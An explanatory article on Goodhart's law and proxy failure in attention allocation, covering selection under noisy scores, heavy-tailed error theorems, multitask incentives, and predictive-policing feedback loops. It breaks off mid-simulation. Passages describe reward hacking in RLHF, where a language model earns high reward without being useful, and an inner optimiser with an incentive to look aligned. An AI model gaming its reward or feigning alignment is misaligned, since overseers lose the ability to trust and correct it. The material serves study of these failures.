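# When learning systems pay attention to the wrong things: proxies for importance and Goodhart's law

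## What is attention allocation in a learning system, and what is a proxy for importance?

Attention allocation is the division of limited processing, memory, training or observation among different items. Any learning system that holds more material than it can work through has to do this. For example, a hypothetical program has stored 1,000 memories of past tasks and has time to examine only 10 of them before it must answer a new task. It has counted how often it used each memory before, so it examines the 10 it has used most and answers without using the other 990.

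The designer wants the program to sort by importance, which is how much working on an item would advance the system's intended goal. Here, that goal is a good answer to the new task. The count of past uses is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of importance, and its value for a given memory is that memory's score. A memory with a score of 212 outranks one with a score of 3, and it may well be more important. But the memory with a score of 3 might record the only earlier time the same fault appeared.

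A program can rarely measure importance directly, though doing so would solve the problem. An item's importance depends on what the program would gain by processing it, and the program finds that out by processing it. To learn what all 1,000 memories are worth for this task, it would have to examine all 1,000, and then it would no longer need to rank them. Importance also depends on what else the program examines. Once it has read one memory of the fault, a second memory of the same fault adds almost nothing, though either would have been valuable alone.

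*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes three broader limits that push goal-directed systems of all kinds to use proxies. The first is legibility, because a system with finite senses and computing power cannot observe many of its goals directly. The second is prediction, because a perfect proxy would often require a model that foresees every consequence of every action. The third is the need to choose. A system that consistently picks the better of any two options (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) has to rank its options, which implies one number per option, however many measurements feed into it. This is why attention allocation so often ends in a score. If a designer combines recency, frequency and topic, the 10 places still go to the items with the 10 highest totals.

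Better hardware reduces the shortage but does not end it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. It points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and therefore cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

### What competes for attention

Several kinds of item compete in this way, each with its usual proxies:

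- Rules and memories: how often or how recently the system used them, or how much credit they collected from past successes.
- Observations: how new they are, or how badly the system predicted them.
- Training examples: how large the model's error on the example is, or how unsure the model is about it.
- Input tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads): the weight that the model's attention operation puts on them.
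- Computations, such as extra layers or extra steps of reasoning: the output of a small learned component that estimates where more work will pay.

The attention operation of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, is much narrower than attention allocation. It computes weights over the tokens and uses them to mix information from one token into another. The standard form saves no computation, because the network processes lightly weighted tokens as well as heavily weighted ones. The weights become a proxy for importance when someone ranks tokens by them, for instance to decide which ones to drop from memory. A system can also allocate attention without a transformer, as the program with 1,000 memories does.

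### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known wording comes from a 1997 essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned a correlation that a government uses to steer an economy. It is also more absolute, though in practice a measure can lose part of its connection to the goal and still be useful.

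Manheim and Garrabrant complain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that people use the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning is unclear. They define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system selects or trains for a high score. Keeping the 500 highest-scoring memories out of 1,000 applies little pressure. Keeping only 10 applies more, and training a system for months to produce high-scoring memories applies a great deal.

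Manheim and Garrabrant's formal set-up fits attention allocation closely. Each possible state *s* of a system has a true value G(*s*), which the person or mechanism in charge (the "regulator") does not know well enough to act on, and a measured value M(*s*). The regulator therefore permits only states where M(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. In the program described above, the states are memories, G is importance, M is the count of past uses, and *c* is the tenth-highest count. Manheim and Garrabrant do not make this connection, and the attention examples that follow are invented to fit their four mechanisms.

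Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the measure. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Suppose a memory's count reflects partly its importance and partly luck, because some memories happened to match a run of similar tasks. Sorting by count then selects for both, so the 10 memories with the highest counts will on average be less important than their counts suggest. They are still likely to be more important than 10 memories drawn at random. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

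Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves beyond the range where the designer checked the proxy, and the proxy behaves differently there. Suppose the designer looked at memories used up to 50 times and found that the ones used more tended to be more important. The memories at the top of the full list have been used thousands of times, but they are greetings and file headers that the program opens on every task. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, meaning that a different process generates the extreme values. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's tolerance. They distinguish a change in regime from model insufficiency, where one relationship holds throughout but the designer has fitted too simple a curve, such as a straight line, to a narrow part of it.

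Under causal Goodhart, an action by the regulator changes the relationship itself. The action can fall on any of three places:

- On the metric. A nightly backup opens every memory saved that week, and each opening adds to the count. Scores rise and no memory becomes more important.
- On a link between importance and the metric. Important memories have high counts because the search step returns them more often. The designer changes the search step to return all memories equally often, and the counts stop depending on importance.
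- On a shared cause. Memories about common topics have high counts and are also worth examining, because those topics keep coming up. The designer then supplies the same large number of tasks on every topic, and the differences in count that remain come from other factors.

All of this can happen even when people correctly understood how the system worked beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses an accurate wind model to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

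Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose the program saves web pages among its memories, and an advertiser who knows about the ranking fills a page with phrases that match many different tasks. The program then opens the page often, which raises its count. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's metric is M = G + X, where X is a component unrelated to the goal, and the other agent favours items in which a high X coincides with its own purpose. This may have no effect over the whole collection, but when the regulator keeps only the high scorers, items with a high X are over-represented, and so are items that serve the agent's purpose. This also happens with real search engines, and John and colleagues include websites tuned to a search algorithm among their examples of failing proxies.

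### Why nobody has to cheat

Stories about Goodhart's law tend to feature people gaming a rule. John and colleagues open with the French administration of Hanoi, which paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902. Residents began to farm rats for the bounty, and apparently also released tailless rats to breed. But John and colleagues insist that the process doesn't require intent, only variety among the items and some mechanism that favours high scores. Some ways to score high do nothing for the goal, and in practice these often take less effort than the ways that help. Random variation will eventually produce them, and selection will keep them. Training has the same effect, since each update strengthens whatever raised the score.

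John and colleagues describe a biological case with the same structure as the example of 10 places and 1,000 memories. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and a newborn that fails to reach a teat dies. In 1920, one observer counted 18 newborn Virginia opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret speed in this race as the mother's proxy for the quality of her offspring, though no opossum planned it. The young are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and an otherwise weak infant with strong forearms will beat a healthier one whose growth was spread evenly across its body.

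John and colleagues also apply the argument to attention. The brain has to divide attention, time and energy among competing neural representations of things and plans, and they treat dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, as one of its proxies for value. An addictive drug interferes directly with the dopamine signal. The connections that represent the drug and its surroundings grow stronger and gain a larger share of these resources, while other activities lose value and the person neglects basic needs. The proxy fails even though the representations cannot try to game it. The underlying neuroscience of addiction is well established, but this article was the first to treat addiction as a case of Goodhart's law.

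Something close to an adversary can appear inside a system even if nobody attacks it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search over a rich enough space can accidentally produce a component that is itself an optimiser, with a somewhat different objective from the search's. That component has an incentive to look aligned with the search that selected it.

### Is proxy failure a general risk?

Generalizing from cases like these, John and colleagues claim that whenever a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, pressure arises that pushes the proxy away from the goal. "Agent" here covers anything subject to the selection, including a memory or a rule. The claim applies when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that many causes can raise the proxy without serving the goal, or serve the goal without raising the proxy.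 A program that ranks memories by how often they are used meets both conditions, because the count determines which memories it examines, and habit or luck can raise the count as easily as merit can.

John and colleagues distinguish pressure towards proxy failure from failure itself. Some proxies have such a direct causal link to the goal that they can't be faked, and others stay informative even as everyone's scores inflate. The constraint they stress most is selection on the regulator itself. For example, a firm whose internal targets drift too far from profit goes bankrupt. The nearest equivalent for a learning system would be a designer who tests the whole system on the real task and discards the scoring rules that do badly. John and colleagues also concede that the link they propose between complexity and failure has not been rigorously tested and that they have no formal model covering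 all their cases, so their claim is a well-illustrated generalisation rather than a law.

In a commentary published with the article, Fernández-Dols (2024) disputes its vocabulary, arguing that proxies should not count as successes or failures because most of them are impossible translations of vague goals into supposedly exact measures. What people call success depends on a social system's willingness to keep up the illusion that it has reached the goal. This objection is strong when the goal is good education. It is weaker for a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, because the designer can check the forecast and can also spend some effort on low-ranked items to see what they would have contributed. The objection also applies to an assistant whose goal is to be helpful, because the goal defines what is important and helpfulness is a vague goal.

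How often maximising a proxy does harm is a separate question. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, adopts the term "proxy failure" and studies it in a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, true value depends on many features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. As the system approaches the maximum of the proxy, every feature that the proxy omits falls to its lowest possible level. This happens because, if an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could lower it and put the freed resources into a feature that the proxy includes.

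Whether maximising a proxy makes things worse depends on where the system started. In one of Neth's examples, true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where neither x nor y can be negative. If we treat this as an allocation problem, which is not Neth's reading, x could be the benefit from processing often-used memories and y the benefit from processing rarely used ones. The best feasible total is about 6.64, with x and y both near 3.32. Maximising x alone leads to x near 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for a system that started at x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but a slight gain for one that started at x = y = 2, with a total of 4.

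Neth calls his condition for harm Actual Balance. It generalises the losing case by requiring that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. So ranking by a crude score can improve a poor allocation but ruin a reasonably balanced one. The result describes only where the optimisation ends up, not how soon the losses begin.

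## Why does choosing the highest-scoring items go wrong?

Ranking by a score can go wrong for two reasons. First, if the scores contain errors, choosing the highest-scoring items favors those whose errors raised their scores most. Second, if the score leaves out something that matters, a system that divides one budget among everything will move resources from what the score omits to what it covers, even if every measurement is perfect.

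The simplest model of the first problem is the one behind regressional Goodhart:

M = G + error

As before, G is importance and M is the score. The error is everything else that raises or lowers the score.

### When every score is equally noisy

Suppose a system holds 100,000 items. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) Their importance follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error follows the same distribution and is independent of importance. The system keeps the 1,000 items with the highest scores, the top 1%.

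These items score 3.77 on average, but their average importance is only 1.88. The rest of the score is error. A standard formula for normal variables gives the expected importance of an item with score *m*:

E[G | M = *m*] = *m* × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

Both variances are 1 in this example, so an item's importance is on average half its score. If the system could measure G directly, its top 1% would have an average importance of 2.67. The noise reduces this by almost 30%, to 1.88, which is still far better than the average of 0 from choosing at random.

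This happens even when the errors are unbiased. They average zero across all 100,000 items, and selection alone raises the average to 1.88 among the chosen items. In auction theory, this is called the winner's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a website about AI alignment, illustrates it with bidders who each make an unbiased but noisy estimate of the value of an item worth $10, so the highest bidder has probably overestimated it.

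In the normal case, choosing more strictly still helps. Average importance rises to 2.38 if the system keeps only the top item in 1,000, and to 3.50 if it keeps only the top item in a million. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that taking the highest measured value is still the best strategy here. But the score becomes less useful for comparing the items that passed, because its correlation with importance falls from 0.71 over the whole collection to about 0.30 within the top 1%.

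A large search can also turn a very weak link between score and error into a serious one. *The random analyst* (2026) studies an analyst who searches many candidate analyses, picks one by some criterion and reports its result. A search over enough candidates can amplify the correlation between the criterion and the error in the reported result, even if that correlation shrinks towards zero.

### When some scores are noisier than others

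Suppose there are two classes of 10,000 items each. Importance has the same distribution in both, with a standard deviation of 1, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first class and 2 in the second. The system processes every item that scores above 3.

Most of the system's attention goes to the items it measures worst. About 900 items pass from the noisy class, and only about 36 from the precisely measured one. The chosen noisy items have a higher average score than the chosen precise ones (4.0 against 3.3), but their average importance is much lower (about 0.8 against about 2.7).

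This happens because, by the formula above, a score of 3 implies an expected importance of 2.4 in the precise class, where most of the variation in scores comes from importance, but only 0.6 in the noisy class. If the system filled all of its roughly 935 places from the precise class, the average importance of its choices would be 1.60, compared with 0.88 when it uses one cutoff for all items. A designer who knew how reliable each score was could correct for this, but a plain ranking does not account for differences in reliability.

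The effect can be strong enough to favour items that are worse on average. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times out of ten, one of the five bad actions has the highest estimate.

The closest published setting to the two-class example comes from research on hiring and admissions. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a decision maker who sees an unbiased estimate of each candidate's quality but doesn't know that the estimates are noisier for one group than for the other. If the difference is statistical, the group selected less often in the past has the noisier estimates, because there is less data about it. By the same reasoning, the noisy class in a learning system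 will often be the items it has processed least.

This advantage for noisy items depends on places being scarce. If the system has room for most of its items and sets the cutoff at −1, 81% of the precise class passes but only 67% of the noisy class, because large errors now push out more items than they pull in. Attention allocation is usually the opposite case, with few places and many candidates.

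### Why the tails of the error matter

So far the errors have followed a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Many quantities instead have heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than e^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*. Power laws are the best-known example. Under a power law, doubling *x* divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, however large *x* is.

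El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model, M = G + error, and mostly assume that the error is independent of G. They look at the correlation between M and G among the items in the top fraction α of scores, and ask what happens to it as α shrinks. Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero and further selection is useless. Under the strong form it becomes negative, and further selection does harm. Which form applies depends on the two distributions:

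| Importance | Error | Result of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls to zero very slowly; importance keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches exactly zero; importance levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative; importance rises, then falls back to the average of a random choice |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation approaches 1 |
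| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Correlation turns negative |

The correlation is negative, even though more important items start with an advantage, because the average margin by which a power-law error exceeds a given level grows with that level. For example, if the error's density falls as *x*^(−3.5), errors of at least *x* average about 1.67*x*. With a cutoff of 10, an item of importance 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. If it passes, its error averages 15 and its score 16. An item of importance 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its score averages 16.7. Among items that pass, those of importance 0 therefore score higher on average than those of importance 1. With an exponential error, the average margin is the same at every level, so the correlation is zero.

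Even the strong form of Goodhart's law does limited harm when the goal is bounded and the error is independent of it and follows a power law. The strictest selection loses everything the system had gained from moderate selection, but it does no worse than choosing at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. They assume that importance and error are independent, that importance has a finite average, and that the error is subexponential. This last condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of importance must also be sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error, so that for some *p* > 1

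*t*^*p* × P(G > *t*) / P(error > *t*) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

Then E[G | M ≥ *t*] approaches the average E[G] as the cutoff *t* rises, so items selected at very high cutoffs have about the same average G as items picked at random.

The opposite result requires an error with a very light tail, meaning that P(error > *t* + 1) / P(error > *t*) → 0. If importance G is independent of the error and has a finite average but no upper limit, the expected importance of the chosen items then grows without limit. Exponential errors fall between the two theorems because their ratio is constant.

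A designer can't use limits of this kind to decide how strict a real system can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that it can be counterproductive to keep a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and importance. At ρ = 0.9 that means keeping at least about half the items, and keeping only the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. This is much too strict as a general rule. It would forbid any selection in the equal-noise example, although keeping the top 1% raised average importance from 0 to 1.88. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own heavy-tailed cases, the rule gives a minimum of about 0.4%, but the strong effect appears only when the system keeps about one item in four million.

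Choosing the highest-scoring item can go wrong even when the measure has a fairly high correlation with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has shown. The measure underestimates this drift but has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version that scores highest on the measure achieves 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

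### Heavy tails in the training of language models

Kwa and colleagues are mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict human judgments and then train a language model to earn high rewards from it. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the language model close to its starting point. They hope the language model will then keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

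With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalty can't guarantee this. A new model can raise the combined probability of all outputs with reward above some very large value *t* to *c*/*t*. These outputs are still rare, but they add at least about *c* to the average reward. As *t* grows, the new model's KL divergence from the old one falls to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true usefulness has a light tail, the new model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while being no more useful than the old one. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such models exist, but think ordinary training is more likely to produce a different model.

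They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. On 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the evidence was ambiguous. An automated search for high-reward sequences found nothing extreme enough to produce the catastrophic case, though it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

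But light tails didn't prevent the problem in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that performance on the true objective starts to fall with enough optimisation against a reward model. Independent, light-tailed errors would not produce that decline. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because the errors are not independent, and the outputs that the reward model overrates may tend to be ones people dislike.

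### When the error depends on importance

The result can change completely if errors are not independent of importance. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which importance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Items with importance between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items receive no error. There are no heavy tails, and the errors average zero at every level of importance. Yet as the cutoff rises, almost every item that passes comes from the middle group, because a large error is much more common than exceptional importance. The average importance of the chosen items therefore stops rising.

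El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The error has the same average (zero) and the same variance at every level of importance, but its tail gets thicker as importance falls. Very high scores then come mostly from very bad items, and the expected importance of the chosen items falls towards minus infinity. A designer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would miss the problem.

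Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, look at dependence more systematically in two cases. In the first, importance and error are jointly normal. Write *a* for the variance of importance, *b* for the variance of the error and *c* for the covariance between them. If *a* is greater than *b*, then for high cutoffs *m*

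E[G | M > *m*] ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

Importance keeps growing with the cutoff, even though its correlation with the score falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. The condition that *a* exceeds *b* ensures that *a* + *c* is positive. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the expected importance of an item with score *m* is −0.25*m*, so higher scores mean less important items over the whole range of scores. A designer could detect that with a small sample, since the overall correlation would already be negative.

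In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, importance follows an exponential distribution and the error follows a power law, linked so that large errors fall mostly on items of low importance. The expected importance of the chosen items then falls as (η/*m*)^(*b* − 1), where *b* now stands for the shape of the power law and η for its smallest value. A larger *b* means a lighter tail and a faster fall in importance. If the cutoff *m* doubles, expected importance drops to a quarter when *b* = 3 and to a sixteenth when *b* = 5. This reverses the usual lesson that heavier tails are worse, but it depends on one particular link between importance and error, and they have no general result for heavy-tailed errors.

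The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it to mean that importance falls to its minimum. They call a selection "weak" if it merely ends up no better than random, even if the correlation turned negative along the way.

### When everything draws on one budget

The second problem can arise without any error. Suppose a learned component divides 100 processing steps between familiar tasks and checks for new kinds of fault. The designer measures its results on the familiar tasks, but nobody measures how well it does the checks. If training rewards only the measured results, it will push the component towards spending all 100 steps on the familiar tasks.

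In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out this argument for employment contracts. They observe that when a job has several tasks, incentive pay also serves to "direct the allocation of the agents' attention among their various duties". In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores neglects curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills that the tests cover.

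In the model, a worker chooses how much attention *t*₁ and *t*₂ to give to two tasks. The employer pays α₁ and α₂ per unit of measured result, plus a fixed amount. If the worker does both tasks, the pay rate for each must equal the cost to the worker of a little more attention to it:

α₁ = ∂C/∂*t*₁ and α₂ = ∂C/∂*t*₂

If attention is interchangeable, the cost C depends only on the total *t*₁ + *t*₂, so the two costs on the right are equal. The worker will then do both tasks only if α₁ = α₂. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and the worker will give the second task no attention whenever the first carries any positive reward.

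Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a building contractor whose client can measure whether the work is finished on time but not how carefully it is done. If the job is worthless without care, the best linear contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

When the two kinds of attention are not interchangeable, the best pay rate for the measured task is

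α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more attention to each task, *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. C₁₂ describes how attention to one task changes how hard it is to attend to the other. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for the measured task is lower. If working on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more. Rewarding the measured task therefore diverts attention from the unmeasured one only if the tasks compete.

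*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this model to AI, treating the designer as the employer and the AI agent as the worker. The pull towards measured tasks carries over easily, but the fixed wage does not, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly and will divide it as the employer asks. That assumption doesn't hold for a component that learns only from its reward, and a constant reward would give its training no direction.

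In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built the model that Neth later used. In this model, optimising an incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum if the process converges. True value U rises with every attribute of the world. A shared constraint C(*s*) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and C also rises with every attribute.

Their main theorem adds two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. First, states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of states with C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u* must be compact for every *u*.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

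One published example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose, using invented starting values, that these two start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the proxy rises throughout, but the total rises only until it reaches 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The total then falls to 14.14 by the time the system stops, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero.

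Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity, the value gained per unit of the shared resource:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ)

At the start, a unit of resource adds seven times as much value through revenue as through diversity, so shifting resources from diversity to revenue increases total value. At 5 each, the sensitivities are equal, and every further shift loses more value than it adds. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the system wastes nothing, small enough steps are certain to help. The designer has to revise the proxy or stop the system before the order of the sensitivities changes.

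The theorem also doesn't apply if the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, because any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. In the example, the loss was limited because no attribute could fall below zero. The attention an item receives can't fall below zero either. Neglect can do unlimited harm only if the consequences of ignoring something can keep getting worse, as they might with an undetected fault.

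*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where the designer can convey only a limited number of bits about the true goal. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the resulting proxy causes a catastrophe. But for any positive number of bits, maximising some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It establishes that a useful combination of proxy and limit exists, but the designer still has to find it.

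## How does allocating attention distort the measurements that guide it?

In the models so far, an item's score is fixed before the system chooses. Often the choice also affects later scores, because the system records outcomes only for the items that received attention (selective measurement). The program with 1,000 memories can test whether a memory helps only by opening it. A memory with no recorded successes may be useless, or the program may never have opened it.

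The distortion depends on whether the score is an average or a total. If it is an average, such as the share of openings in which a memory helped, the program will correct scores that are too high, because it keeps opening those memories and records their failures. Scores that are too low stay wrong because the program stops opening those memories. If the score is a total, such as the number of times a memory has helped, overrated memories can also keep their high rank. A total never falls, and each success makes the program more likely to open the memory again and record another success. Networks that route inputs to expert subnetworks can reinforce early preferences in a similar way.

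### Two places and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out what happens to recorded crime totals when software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. They do not mention Goodhart's law, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is causal Goodhart, because allocating patrols changes the metric.

Suppose an officer visits one of two places each day. A visit to place A finds an incident with probability 0.11, and a visit to place B finds one with probability 0.10. An urn holds balls labelled A or B, which stand for past finds. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the place on its label and puts the ball back. If the visit finds an incident, the officer adds another ball with the same label. When a fraction *x* of the balls are A balls, the chances on a given day are

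P(new A ball) = 0.11*x*

P(new B ball) = 0.10(1 − *x*)

A's share of the new balls is therefore

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)).

At *x* = 0.5 this is 52.4%, which matches A's true share of the incidents. But the new balls raise *x*, and at *x* = 0.524 A's share of new balls is 54.8%. The share of new balls exceeds *x* at every value between 0 and 1, because 0.11 is larger than any weighted average of 0.11 and 0.10. The drift stops only when *x* reaches 1. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by Henrik Renlund to prove that this happens with probability 1, so in the long run the officer makes nearly all visits to A, although A's rate is only a tenth higher than B's.

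If the two rates are equal, there is no drift, and the share settles at a random value, so the officer never learns that the places are the same. The final share has a Beta(*n*_A, *n*_B) distribution, where *n*_A and *n*_B are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each kind at the start, every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The theorem does not cover speed, and with rates this close the drift is extremely slow. If we ignore luck, the ratio of A balls to B balls grows roughly as the eleventh root of the number of A balls. From 10 balls of each kind, A would need roughly 13,000 visits to reach a 60% share. To reach 90%, its count would have to grow about 31-billion-fold. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck matter more than the difference in rates. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when the system forgets old finds.

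Whether the result is a failure depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, so A should receive 52.4% of them. If the goal were to find as many incidents as possible and the rates never changed, it would be best to visit A every day, which yields an average of 0.11 incidents per visit, compared with about 0.105 under the proportional split. But the urn is also the officer's only record of how incidents are distributed, and that record is badly wrong. If B's rate later doubled, an officer who had stopped going there wouldn't notice.

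### Correcting for where the system looked

The distortion arises because the urn multiplies each place's incident rate by its chance of a visit. Ensign and colleagues cancel that chance with a second draw. After each find, the officer draws another ball and records the find only if this ball carries the other place's label:

P(new A ball) = *x* × 0.11 × (1 − *x*)

P(new B ball) = (1 − *x*) × 0.10 × *x*

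Both lines contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), which cancels, so A's share of new balls is 0.11/(0.11 + 0.10) = 52.4%, whatever the urn holds. As new balls come to outnumber the original ones, A's share of the whole urn approaches 52.4% too.

A system that visits A nine times in ten discards nine-tenths of its finds at A and one-tenth of its finds at B. It keeps only about 17% of all finds, so it learns most slowly when the allocation is most lopsided. The officer could instead keep every find and weight each one by 1 divided by the probability of the visit. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a form of inverse-probability weighting.

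Residents' reports enter the record without a patrol, so they weaken the feedback loop. If these reports carry the same weight as incidents found by patrols, and residents report at the true rates, A's final share in this example is about 53.6% under Ensign and colleagues' formula. This removes most of the distortion, but the assumption that residents report at the true rates is optimistic.

A designer may also want something other than patrols in proportion to crime, such as giving offenders the same chance of arrest in every district. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) uses this as its fairness condition. It studies an allocator that learns from arrests made during its own earlier deployments, and gives an algorithm that provably overcomes the resulting feedback loop.

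### Simulations of policing in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues built on *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), a study of drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

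The algorithm produced that result without feedback, by reproducing records that were already lopsided. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which every targeted location recorded 20% more crime, and the extra records went into the next day's predictions. Compared with a run without the extra records, the predicted crime rate for targeted locations climbed relative to the rest of the city.

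Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. She adds that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong. The result does depend on the assumption that patrols raise recorded crime by 20%. The simulation shows how the algorithm responds to such an increase, but it does not measure how large the increase is. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because vendors have not released their raw data.

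Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their urn model. The two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Their estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, so older records gradually dropped out. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the first neighbourhood moved towards 100% without the correction and towards 56.7% with it.

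Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times using PredPol's algorithm, trained on the previous 180 days of records. The patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct ones. When they filtered the finds before feeding them to the algorithm, the shares still fluctuated, but around the correct values.

### When attention changes what there is to find

In the urn model, a visit changes the record but leaves the incident rates alone. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, describe and extend a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues from 2020 in which attention also changes the rates. At each step, a policy divides 6 units of attention among 5 sites. The number of incidents at a site is random, with an average equal to the site's current rate. Each unit can find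 one incident, so

incidents found = min(units of attention, incidents that occurred).

A site's rate then falls by 0.1 for each unit it received, or rises by 0.1 if it received none. The reward adds points for incidents found and subtracts them for incidents missed. Yu and colleagues measure unfairness as the largest gap between any two sites in the share of incidents found.

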